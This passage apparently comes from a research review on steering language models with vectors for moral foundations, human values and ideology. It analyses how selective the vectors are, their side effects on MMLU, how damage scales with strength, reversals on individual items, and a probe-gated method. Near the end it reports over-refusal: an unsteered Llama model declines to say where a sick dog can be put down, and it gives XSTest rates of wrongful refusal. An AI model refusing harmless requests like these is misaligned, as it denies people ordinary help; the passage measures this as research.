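More careful methods may not make steering more selective. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested vectors that each contrast one ethical framework with a neutral alternative. At up to twice their natural length, no pair of these vectors was more than about a sixth as selective as prompts that asked for the frameworks. The result held for vectors built in other ways, and for steering at other layers or at three layers at once. It also held with a second judge model from another family, and in a comparison of the activations, which involves no judge.

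Suppose, for example, that text in framework A differs from neutral text by (3, 1, 0) and text in framework B by (3, 0, 1). The first number represents what all moral reasoning has in common, the second is specific to A, and the third is specific to B. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and steering with either mostly adds the common part. Subtracting B from A gives (0, 1, −1), which removes the common part.

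*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* reports that this remedy partly works. In every model, a direction between two frameworks, applied at more than its natural length, achieved between a quarter and four tenths of the selectivity of prompting. Stronger steering gave no further gain without making the text less coherent. A direction from B to A also weakens B as it promotes A, so someone who wants a model to value loyalty more and authority no less can't use a direction from authority to loyalty.

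Yu and colleagues build their main vectors in the way that worked badly here, by contrasting each foundation with breaches of convention. The result may not carry over, because it concerns ethical frameworks, which are ways of reasoning, while foundations are kinds of concern. But Yu and colleagues can't rule out that it does, because they score only the foundation that matches the vector. Five vectors and five foundations give 25 possible shifts per model, and they report only five, which leaves out 280 off-target shifts across the 14 models. They score the sparse composites in the same way.

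A vector that raised all five scores equally would therefore produce the same dose–response slopes as one that raised only its target. The researchers already have the vectors, the layers and the questionnaire, so to distinguish the two cases they would only need to score the remaining items under each vector.

### The probe matrix and the revenge case

Hu and colleagues looked at all the foundations, but measured the effects inside the model. They added each of their five moral vectors to the activations of a Llama-3.1 model at a strength of 2, then used their ten-class probe to measure how much each of the ten probabilities changed.

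Each vector moved its own foundation as intended. The care vector raised the probability of care as a virtue by 0.113 and lowered that of care as a vice by 0.118. For the sanctity vector, the changes were +0.313 and −0.188. But the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probability of authority as a virtue, and all five vectors lowered the probability of sanctity as a vice.

Hu and colleagues read the first pattern as a sign that the concepts overlap in meaning. This is plausible for loyalty and authority, but the probe also tended to confuse the two on ordinary sentences, so part of the apparent spill-over may be probe error. The ten class probabilities must also add up to 1, so a rise in one forces a fall in at least one other, even if the vector had no effect on that foundation.

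They interpret the fall in sanctity-vice as evidence that virtue fundamentally requires distance from degradation. A simpler explanation is that the virtue sentences share a pleasant tone. Sanctity-vice words such as "filth" and "obscene" are among the most unpleasant in the moral dictionaries, so steering towards pleasantness of any kind would make that class less likely.

One of their examples suggests similar spill-over in the model's writing. Asked to continue a sentence about a team's defeat, the unsteered model had the coach call the players losers. When steered with the loyalty vector, the model had the coach tell them they had to work together. The new line expresses team spirit, but it is also kinder, and a reader who didn't know which vector was used might have guessed it was the one for care.

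Spill-over becomes a practical problem when two foundations support opposite responses. Hu and colleagues describe a son who kills the scammer who stole his elderly mother's life savings. The killing may show loyalty to his family but violate care, so a vector that promotes loyalty everywhere might lead a model to approve of it. They suggest this may be why single vectors, and an average of all five, only modestly improved the model's handling of harmful requests. They did not measure how the model represents the revenge case or test whether the loyalty vector changes its judgment.

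Their answer is to decide for each text which vectors to add. The probe estimates how likely the text is to express each vice, and the method sets the weight of each foundation's vector to:

weight = max(0, probability of the vice − 0.2) × base strength

Suppose the probe gives the revenge case a probability of 0.55 for the vice side of care and 0.10 for the vice side of loyalty. The care vector then gets a weight of 0.35 times the base strength, and the loyalty vector gets none. This weighting avoids promoting loyalty where loyalty is the problem. However, it doesn't correct the care vector's effects on the other foundations, and it depends on a probe that misclassifies about a third of sentences of the kind it was built to classify.

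### Social biases, cultures and other kinds of value

Researchers met the same difficulty before anyone steered moral foundations. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered the company's own model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with features related to social biases from a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic had trained. Within a moderate range of strengths, the features could shift the model's biases without greatly harming its abilities, but they often affected more than the bias in their label. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also affected measured age bias.

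Similarly, steering a model along one cultural axis with a dense vector can shift it along another. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* measured two axes on which societies differ and steered models along one at a time. The entanglement ratio, which is the size of the unintended shift relative to the intended one, averaged between 0.56 and 0.71 for vector steering. In legal scenarios it was 0.52 for a Llama model and 0.77 for a Gemma model.

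Across countries in the World Values Survey, the two axes correlate at 0.474, and the study suggests that the entanglement mirrors this dependency. The correlation explains only some of the entanglement. If both axes have the same spread, the expected ratio is about 0.47, and the averages are all higher. Even 0.47 may be too high, because the correlation describes whole countries, which tend to show stronger links between values than individuals do.

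Moral steering could also affect non-moral judgements. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate sentences for both morality and grammar. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with human ones and hardly depended on grammar, but its grammar ratings depended partly on how moral the sentence was. A vector that made this model see more wrongdoing might therefore also make it find more grammatical errors, which a moral questionnaire would not detect.

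Spill-over also depends on which moral vector is used, so results for one vector are a poor guide to those for another. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steered with vectors for consequentialist, emotional and relational considerations and then tested the model on ETHICS, a benchmark of general moral judgement. Accuracy stayed high with the relational vector at all strengths but fell with the consequentialist and emotional vectors at high strengths, where the emphasis on one kind of consideration began to conflict with the benchmark's broader standards.

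### Human values and political ideology

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values predicts which other values should move when one does. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power, for example, is close to achievement and opposed to universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people. When *Value Portrait* (2025) steered GPT-4o towards power, the model's achievement score rose by 0.49 and its universalism score fell by 1.10. Other pairs of values also moved as the theory predicts.

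*Steering Geometry* (2026) tests this idea systematically by steering a model towards each of 20 Schwartz values and measuring the change in accuracy on each of the others, which gives 380 off-target effects per method. One can then check whether these effects are positive for neighbouring values and negative for opposing ones. The equivalent test for the five moral foundations would give 20 off-target effects, with larger positive effects expected within the binding cluster than between clusters.

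Yu and colleagues tested a smaller set of predictions with their vector from authority to care. Pushing towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the model describe itself as more liberal on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The table converts some of their slopes into the shift at a relative strength of 0.20:

| Model | Universalism | Benevolence | Tradition | Conformity | Ideology |
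|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted direction | up | up | down | down | down |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | +0.18 | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.24 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.22 | +0.03 |

The values moved as predicted in most of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector acts on a structure that moral foundations share with other values and political ideology. On this reading, the extra movement is a success, because a vector that captured a real moral concern should also shift the attitudes that correlate with that concern in people.

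The results for values give this reading some support. However, Yu and colleagues subtract each model's average rating from its value scores, as is standard for this questionnaire. This removes any general tendency to agree, but it also prevents the scores from all rising together. If universalism and benevolence go up, other values have to go down on average, so the fall in tradition and conformity is only partly independent evidence.

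In Yu and colleagues' table, steering shifted ideology in the predicted direction in only four of 14 models, although they write in the main text that it recovers the known link between the binding foundations and conservatism. Six models shifted the opposite way, and the other four barely shifted. They blame the noise of a single question and training that discourages models from stating political views. Such training could explain the four models that barely shifted, which are all instruction-tuned. But it can't explain four of the six that shifted the wrong way, because those are base models, which never had it.

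The same shifts could be unwelcome to someone who only wanted a more caring assistant, because steering towards care might also make the model less attached to tradition. This is less of a concern for the vector that Yu and colleagues used here, which was designed to steer away from authority, so a weaker attachment to conformity is close to its intended effect. The vectors from their main experiments would be a better test of unrequested change, but they did not test how those vectors affect values or ideology.

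The political shifts that did occur were small. In the three Qwen2.5 base models, self-described ideology moved towards the liberal end by 0.12 to 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. An assistant's self-description is a poor measure of political change, though, because a model trained to call itself neutral could keep doing so while its advice on policing or school discipline changed. Detecting that would require comparing the model's answers to policy questions with and without steering.

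## Side effects and brittleness

Steering can also harm abilities unrelated to morality. A vector that raises a model's care score is of little use if it also makes the model much worse at chemistry, and this kind of damage tends to grow with the steering strength. Steering can be brittle as well. A vector may work on average but push many individual answers the wrong way, or stop working when someone rewords the prompt, and lowering the strength fixes neither problem.

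### General knowledge under steering

Yu and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They gave the same 2,000 randomly chosen questions to 11 of their 14 models, leaving out the three largest base models to save compute. They counted the option (A, B, C or D) with the highest logit at the end of the prompt as the answer, so the models wrote nothing, as on the questionnaire. They steered with dense vectors at relative strengths of up to ±0.40, twice the range of their main experiments. The table shows how the scores of six models changed, in percentage points.

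| Model | Unsteered score | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 79.10% | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.40% | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.90% | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 60.25% | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 68.90% | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
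| Mistral-7B (base) | 56.40% | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |

Within ±0.20, the largest loss was 2.25 points, and nine of the 11 models lost less than one point. At ±0.40, the largest loss was 5.2 points. One question is worth 0.05 points, so many of the smaller changes reflect only a few questions. If steering changed whether 100 answers were correct, with gains and losses equally likely, the score would typically move by about half a point.

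Yu and colleagues conclude that steering within ±0.20 preserves the models' abilities. They set that limit at the largest strength that passed their test of those abilities, so the losses within it are small partly because of how they chose it. They also report only one figure per model and strength, although each model has five vectors. Every figure is a multiple of 0.05, as a single run on 2,000 questions would produce, so they probably tested only one vector per model. The other four could do more or less damage.

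The figures for sparse composites include changes such as −0.17 and −1.56, which a single run can't produce, so they are probably averages over several foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the composites lowered the score by about 3.4 points at both −0.20 and +0.20, while the dense vector lowered it by 0.6 or less. In the other three models, the composites lowered it by at most 1.3 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments started from different unsteered scores. If 3.4 points is an average, at least one composite lowered the score by that much or more.

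One of the 11 dense results is uninformative because Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct started near chance, at 26.45%, leaving its score almost no room to fall. The model's base version scored 76.25% in the sparse experiments.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that tuned models are more robust than base models, perhaps because tuning makes their representations more redundant. But in three of the four pairs they tested, they steered the two versions at different layers. In Qwen2.5-7B they used layer 3 for the tuned version and layer 18 for the base version. In Mistral-7B they used layer 11 for the tuned version and layer 31, at the very end of the network, for the base version. They used the same layer for both versions only in Llama-3.1-8B, where the tuned version lost more.

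Accuracy can miss some of the damage that steering does. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.4, and the other three options get 0.2 each. The model is much less certain, but it still gets the question right.

A multiple-choice test also can't detect damage to fluency, because it scores only one prediction per question. A chatbot steered at every token has many more chances to go wrong. If each token carried a 0.5% risk of derailing the text, about 63% of 200-token answers would go wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found most of their Qwen3-1.7B answers damaged at a relative strength of about a third, while Yu and colleagues' models lost at most 5.2 points on MMLU even at a relative strength of 0.40. The two studies used different models and directions, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a stable MMLU score as evidence that a model still writes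 fluently.

Yu and colleagues leave changes in refusals, bias and toxicity to future work. Refusals seem especially relevant to moral vectors, because steering towards care could make a model refuse more requests and steering towards authority could make it comply with more. A test of general knowledge would not detect either change.

### Why damage may grow faster than the effect

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that the intended effect of steering grows in proportion to its strength, while the harm grows with the square of the strength. This gives a theoretical reason to expect mild steering to do little harm.

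They measure behaviour with a score B, the probability of answers that show the desired behaviour minus the probability of answers that don't, so B lies between −1 and 1. They measure helpfulness by P, the probability of the right answer to an unrelated question. If r is the steering coefficient, their two theorems have this form:

B(r) ≥ tanh(a·r + artanh B₀)

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·c·(1 + b²r²/2)]

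B₀ and P₀ are the values without steering. tanh is nearly straight near 0 and levels off at −1 and 1, and artanh is its inverse. The constant a measures how strongly steering separates desired from undesired answers, and b measures how much it disturbs answers to other questions. The constant c is at most 1, and when it is below 1, the limit on helpfulness starts above the true value.

For example, suppose a model has B₀ = −0.5 and P₀ = 0.9, with a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 1. The values of a and b are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated experimentally, but c = 1 is a simplification.

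| Steering coefficient r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score is at least | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Probability of the right answer is at most | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Increasing r from 0 to 2 raises the minimum behaviour score by 0.92 and lowers the limit on helpfulness by only 0.03. Increasing it from 4 to 8 raises the minimum behaviour score by only 0.10 and lowers the limit on helpfulness by 0.20. At r = 30, the behaviour score would be very close to 1, but the model would answer at most 11% of such questions correctly.

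The square arises because gains on some questions cancel most of the losses on others. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every question, and a push unrelated to the questions raises that probability on half of them and lowers it on the other half. A small push might change the probability to 0.937 on the first half and 0.845 on the second, for an average of 0.891 and a loss of 0.009. A push twice as strong gives 0.961 and 0.768, for an average of 0.864 and a loss of 0.036, about four times as large.

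This assumes that the push is random with respect to right and wrong answers. If it favoured wrong answers more often than right ones, the losses wouldn't cancel and would grow in proportion to the steering strength. The assumption is plausible for a care vector and chemistry questions, but less so for questions about law or medical ethics, where a general inclination towards care could favour particular answers.

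The theorem about behaviour assumes that steering cleanly separates desired from undesired answers by the final layer. A loyalty vector that also raises authority, or that works only on certain questions, may not satisfy this assumption.

The limit on helpfulness is also only an upper limit. It means that strong steering must do harm, but weak steering could still do more harm than the square suggests. The claim that weak steering does little harm therefore needs support from measurements.

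Wolf and colleagues measured both quantities in Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version away from harmful and racist answers and the chat version towards them. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive. The probability of right answers in three MMLU subjects fell slowly when the coefficient was near zero and faster as it moved away from zero, and a coding test gave a similar curve. These results support the predicted shapes but don't show that the theory can forecast the size of the effect, because Wolf and colleagues fitted the constants to the curves. The fitted values of a ranged from 0.5 to 3, while direct estimates from the activations ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.

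The MMLU figures of Yu and colleagues can also be used to check how the loss from moral vectors grows with steering strength. Averaging the losses at −ρ and +ρ removes any part of the change that reverses with the sign. Doubling the strength from 0.20 to 0.40 should then quadruple the average loss if it grows with the square of the strength, or double it if it grows in proportion.

| Average loss over both signs (points) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Loss at 0.40 ÷ loss at 0.20 |
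|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.08 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.18 | 1.05 | 2.03 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.80 | 2.05 | 3.25 | 4.50 | 2.2 |

Llama's losses grow roughly with the square of the strength, though its loss at 0.20 is only nine questions. Mistral's losses are nearly proportional to the strength, and Qwen's pattern lies in between. The averages also hide an asymmetry in Qwen, which did best at +0.10 but lost 0.95, 2.15, 3.45 and 5.20 points at the four negative strengths. Those losses are nearly proportional to the strength too, so weak negative steering wasn't nearly harmless in this model. Halving the strength may cut the harm to a quarter for some vectors but only to half for others.

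### Averages that hide reversals

These figures are all averages over many questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions instead in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both now old, on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Most of the datasets were about a model's persona or behaviours that matter for AI safety, such as telling users what they want to hear.

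For each dataset, Tan and colleagues built a vector by contrastive activation addition and applied it at seven strengths. They measured how far the logit of the intended answer exceeded that of the other answer, then fitted a line to this difference against strength. They calculated the line's slope for each question and for the whole dataset.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative, so adding the vector made the intended answer less likely on those questions. The average slope can hide this. If 55 questions have a slope of +2 and 45 have a slope of −1, the average is +0.65, and a researcher who looks only at the average would conclude that steering works.

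A good linear fit doesn't rule out this problem either, because the average of many straight lines is a straight line, whichever way the individual lines point. Nearly half the items behind one of Yu and colleagues' dose–response slopes could therefore move the wrong way, and the slope would still pass their filter with an R² close to 1.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced their examples so that the intended answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No", but the models were still easier to steer towards some answers than others. "Yes" was generally easier than "No", while the easier letter depended on the dataset. Steering worked better towards B in a dataset about accepting correction, and towards A in one about a model's awareness of being a language model.

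Comparing answers before and after steering controls for an ordinary preference for one option, but not for this bias, which affects the change itself. The bias explained only part of the variation, and in many datasets most of the variation remained unexplained.

Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent them along a single direction, or may split what people regard as one behaviour into several. Loyalty could be split this way, with different directions for loyalty to a country, a family and an employer, and the average of the three might not work well for any of them.

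### A different prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector built with one prompt works with another. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They compared the original vector with a new one built with the changed prompt. For example, if the original vector has a slope of 0.6 on the changed prompt and the new vector has a slope of 0.8, the original achieves 75% of the new vector's effect.

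Datasets with large slopes under the original prompt tended to have large slopes under changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, the effects were weaker on average after the change, and the vectors transferred poorly for several behaviours.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the model already behaved similarly under both. The relation was weak, but it suggests a limitation, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

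The two models largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, not the size of the slopes. Yu and colleagues used the same scenarios for all their models and still found slopes about 20 times as large in the tuned version of Mistral-7B as in the base version.

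For moral steering, the system prompt is the most practical concern. Yu and colleagues tested transfer by moving from scenarios to questionnaire items, but their dose–response experiments use only one questionnaire prompt. A deployed assistant works under a system prompt that may describe it as a cautious tutor or a loyal employee. Andersen and Dichas found that one sentence about being a survey respondent changed how Qwen3-8B handled a reversed scale, so the same steering vector could well have different effects under different personas.

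### Reversals in moral steering

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report effects for individual items, and Andersen and Dichas give totals for each foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the loyalty vector raised the average loyalty rating by about 0.16 points at the highest strength. All six items might have risen by about that much, or they might have changed by +0.9, +0.6, +0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, which gives nearly the same average. In the second case, the vector would mainly have changed which kinds of loyalty the model endorses, rather than how strongly it endorses loyalty overall.

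The share of negative item slopes in existing data from Yu and colleagues would indicate how common reversals are. They score each of the 36 items separately before averaging, so they have 504 slopes across 14 models under the matching vectors.

Hu and colleagues' results limit how common some reversals can be in free text. At the highest positive strength, the judge model classified between 1% and 7% of completions as vicious, depending on the foundation, so few can have moved from virtuous or neutral to vicious. Shifts from virtuous to neutral could be more common. With the loyalty vector, 35% of completions were neutral at that strength, up from 30% without steering, but these shares don't show how many individual completions changed in each direction.

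### Recognising an unreliable vector

If people could spot an unreliable vector before using it, they could rebuild or discard it. Braun looked for signs of unreliability in the examples used to build a vector, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and datasets from the same collection as Tan and colleagues. His thesis, dated June 2025 and made public in 2026, follows the paper *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). It extends the earlier findings on one of the same models, so it isn't an independent replication. Two more recent studies cover other models. Bhattarai and Alhanai found large differences between datasets in six models, and Fan and colleagues found large differences between concepts in three.

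One of Braun's two warning signs is disagreement between the examples. For each pair of opposing examples, he computes the cosine similarity between the difference in their activations and the final vector. In the earlier three-number example, the first betrayal minus the first breach of etiquette gives (5, 2, −3), and the second pair gives (1, 6, 3). The final vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the similarities are 0.75 and 0.80.

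These scores would be high even for two differences with nothing in common, because each makes up half of the average. For n perpendicular differences of equal length, each one's similarity with the average is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two pairs and 0.07 for 200. An agreement of 0.75 is therefore almost meaningless with two pairs, but with 200 it is far above what unrelated differences would give.

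The other sign is overlap between the two sets of activations along the vector. Hu and colleagues could compute both measures because their data pairs each virtue sentence with a vice sentence. Yu and colleagues' scenarios aren't paired, so overlap is the easier measure for them to check.

Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates the model's representation of a behaviour. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Examples would also point in different directions if some were mislabelled, or if the dataset mixed two behaviours that each had a linear representation. A researcher should correct the labels in the first case and build a separate vector for each behaviour in the second. A nonlinear method would be the natural next step only if neither helps.

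### More examples

A simple way to improve a vector is to average over more pairs. Suppose every difference between paired activations contains the same component of length 1, plus a random component of length 5 that is perpendicular to it. The random part of an average over n pairs has a typical length of 5/√n, so the average has roughly this cosine similarity with the shared direction:

1 / √(1 + 25/n)

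The similarity rises from 0.20 for one pair to 0.71 for 25 pairs, 0.94 for 200 and 0.97 for 400. This is a strong argument against using a single pair, as Andersen and Dichas did, and it suggests that the roughly 200 scenarios per foundation that Yu and colleagues used are enough to remove most of the random noise.

Using more examples doesn't eliminate reversals, however. Tan and colleagues built each vector from about 400 examples, 40% of a dataset of about 1,000 questions, and many vectors still pushed the model the wrong way on a large number of questions. Averaging over more examples estimates the average difference more precisely, but that difference may not suit every input.

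### Scaling the strength

Yu and colleagues scale the steering strength to the average activation length, which guards against the kind of excessive push that may have flattened the answers of Andersen and Dichas's Qwen models. However, the same relative strength can still have different effects. At a relative strength of +0.20, Mistral's base version lost 2.25 points on MMLU, while Llama's base version gained 0.15. Even within Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, composites and the dense vector did very different amounts of damage at the same relative strength. Relative strength is therefore a sensible starting point, but researchers still have to measure the damage for each direction and set a limit accordingly.

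### Steering only when a detector responds

The two remedies above apply the vector to every input. Adaptive Moral Fusion, a method from Hu and colleagues that weights each vector by a probe's output, steers the model only when the probability of some vice exceeds 0.2.

Adaptive Moral Fusion was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two benchmarks. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and XSTest measures the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that it wrongly refuses. With Adaptive Moral Fusion, the model fulfilled 19.66% of the harmful requests and refused 2.00% of the harmless ones. Both rates were higher without steering. Fixed vectors also improved on the unsteered model, but by less.

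The published examples show both kinds of change. When asked to promote a cleaning product made from bleach and vinegar, the unsteered model wrote an enthusiastic advertisement, but the steered model warned that the mixture produces toxic chlorine gas. When asked where to have a sick dog put down, the unsteered model declined to help, but the steered model expressed sympathy and suggested a veterinarian.

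The second example contradicts Hu and colleagues' explanation of these results, that the method steers only when it detects a genuine moral violation. If the detector had not responded to the question about the dog, the weights would have been zero and the model would have refused as before. The method can reduce wrongful refusals only if the detector responds to harmless requests. The vectors then seem to make the model more willing to help with some requests and less willing with others, which is useful but needs a different explanation.

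The design of the probe makes such responses likely. None of its ten classes is for text without moral content, so the class probabilities average 0.1 even for a cake recipe, and a vice could exceed 0.2 by chance. A class for neutral text would be a natural improvement.

Hu and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0 to 0.4 on the same two benchmarks. Both error rates were lowest at 0.2, the value they used for their main results. They say they chose it after inspecting the probe, but it is also the best value on the test data, so the error rates on new requests could be higher. They don't report how the method affects general knowledge or fluency.

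Even an imperfect detector can limit side effects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a detector responds to 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It triggers steering on 8 harmful and 99 harmless requests. Most of that steering is unnecessary, but the other 893 requests are not steered. If steering lowers accuracy by two points wherever it is active, the average drop across all 1,000 requests is about 0.2 points.

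To test whether the moral content of the vectors matters, researchers could keep the detector and replace the vectors with random ones of the same length. They could also report how often the detector responds to ordinary requests, and repeat the MMLU test with it switched on. Clamping sparse features might also limit steering to relevant text, but Yu and colleagues haven't tested whether this would prevent the 3.4-point loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
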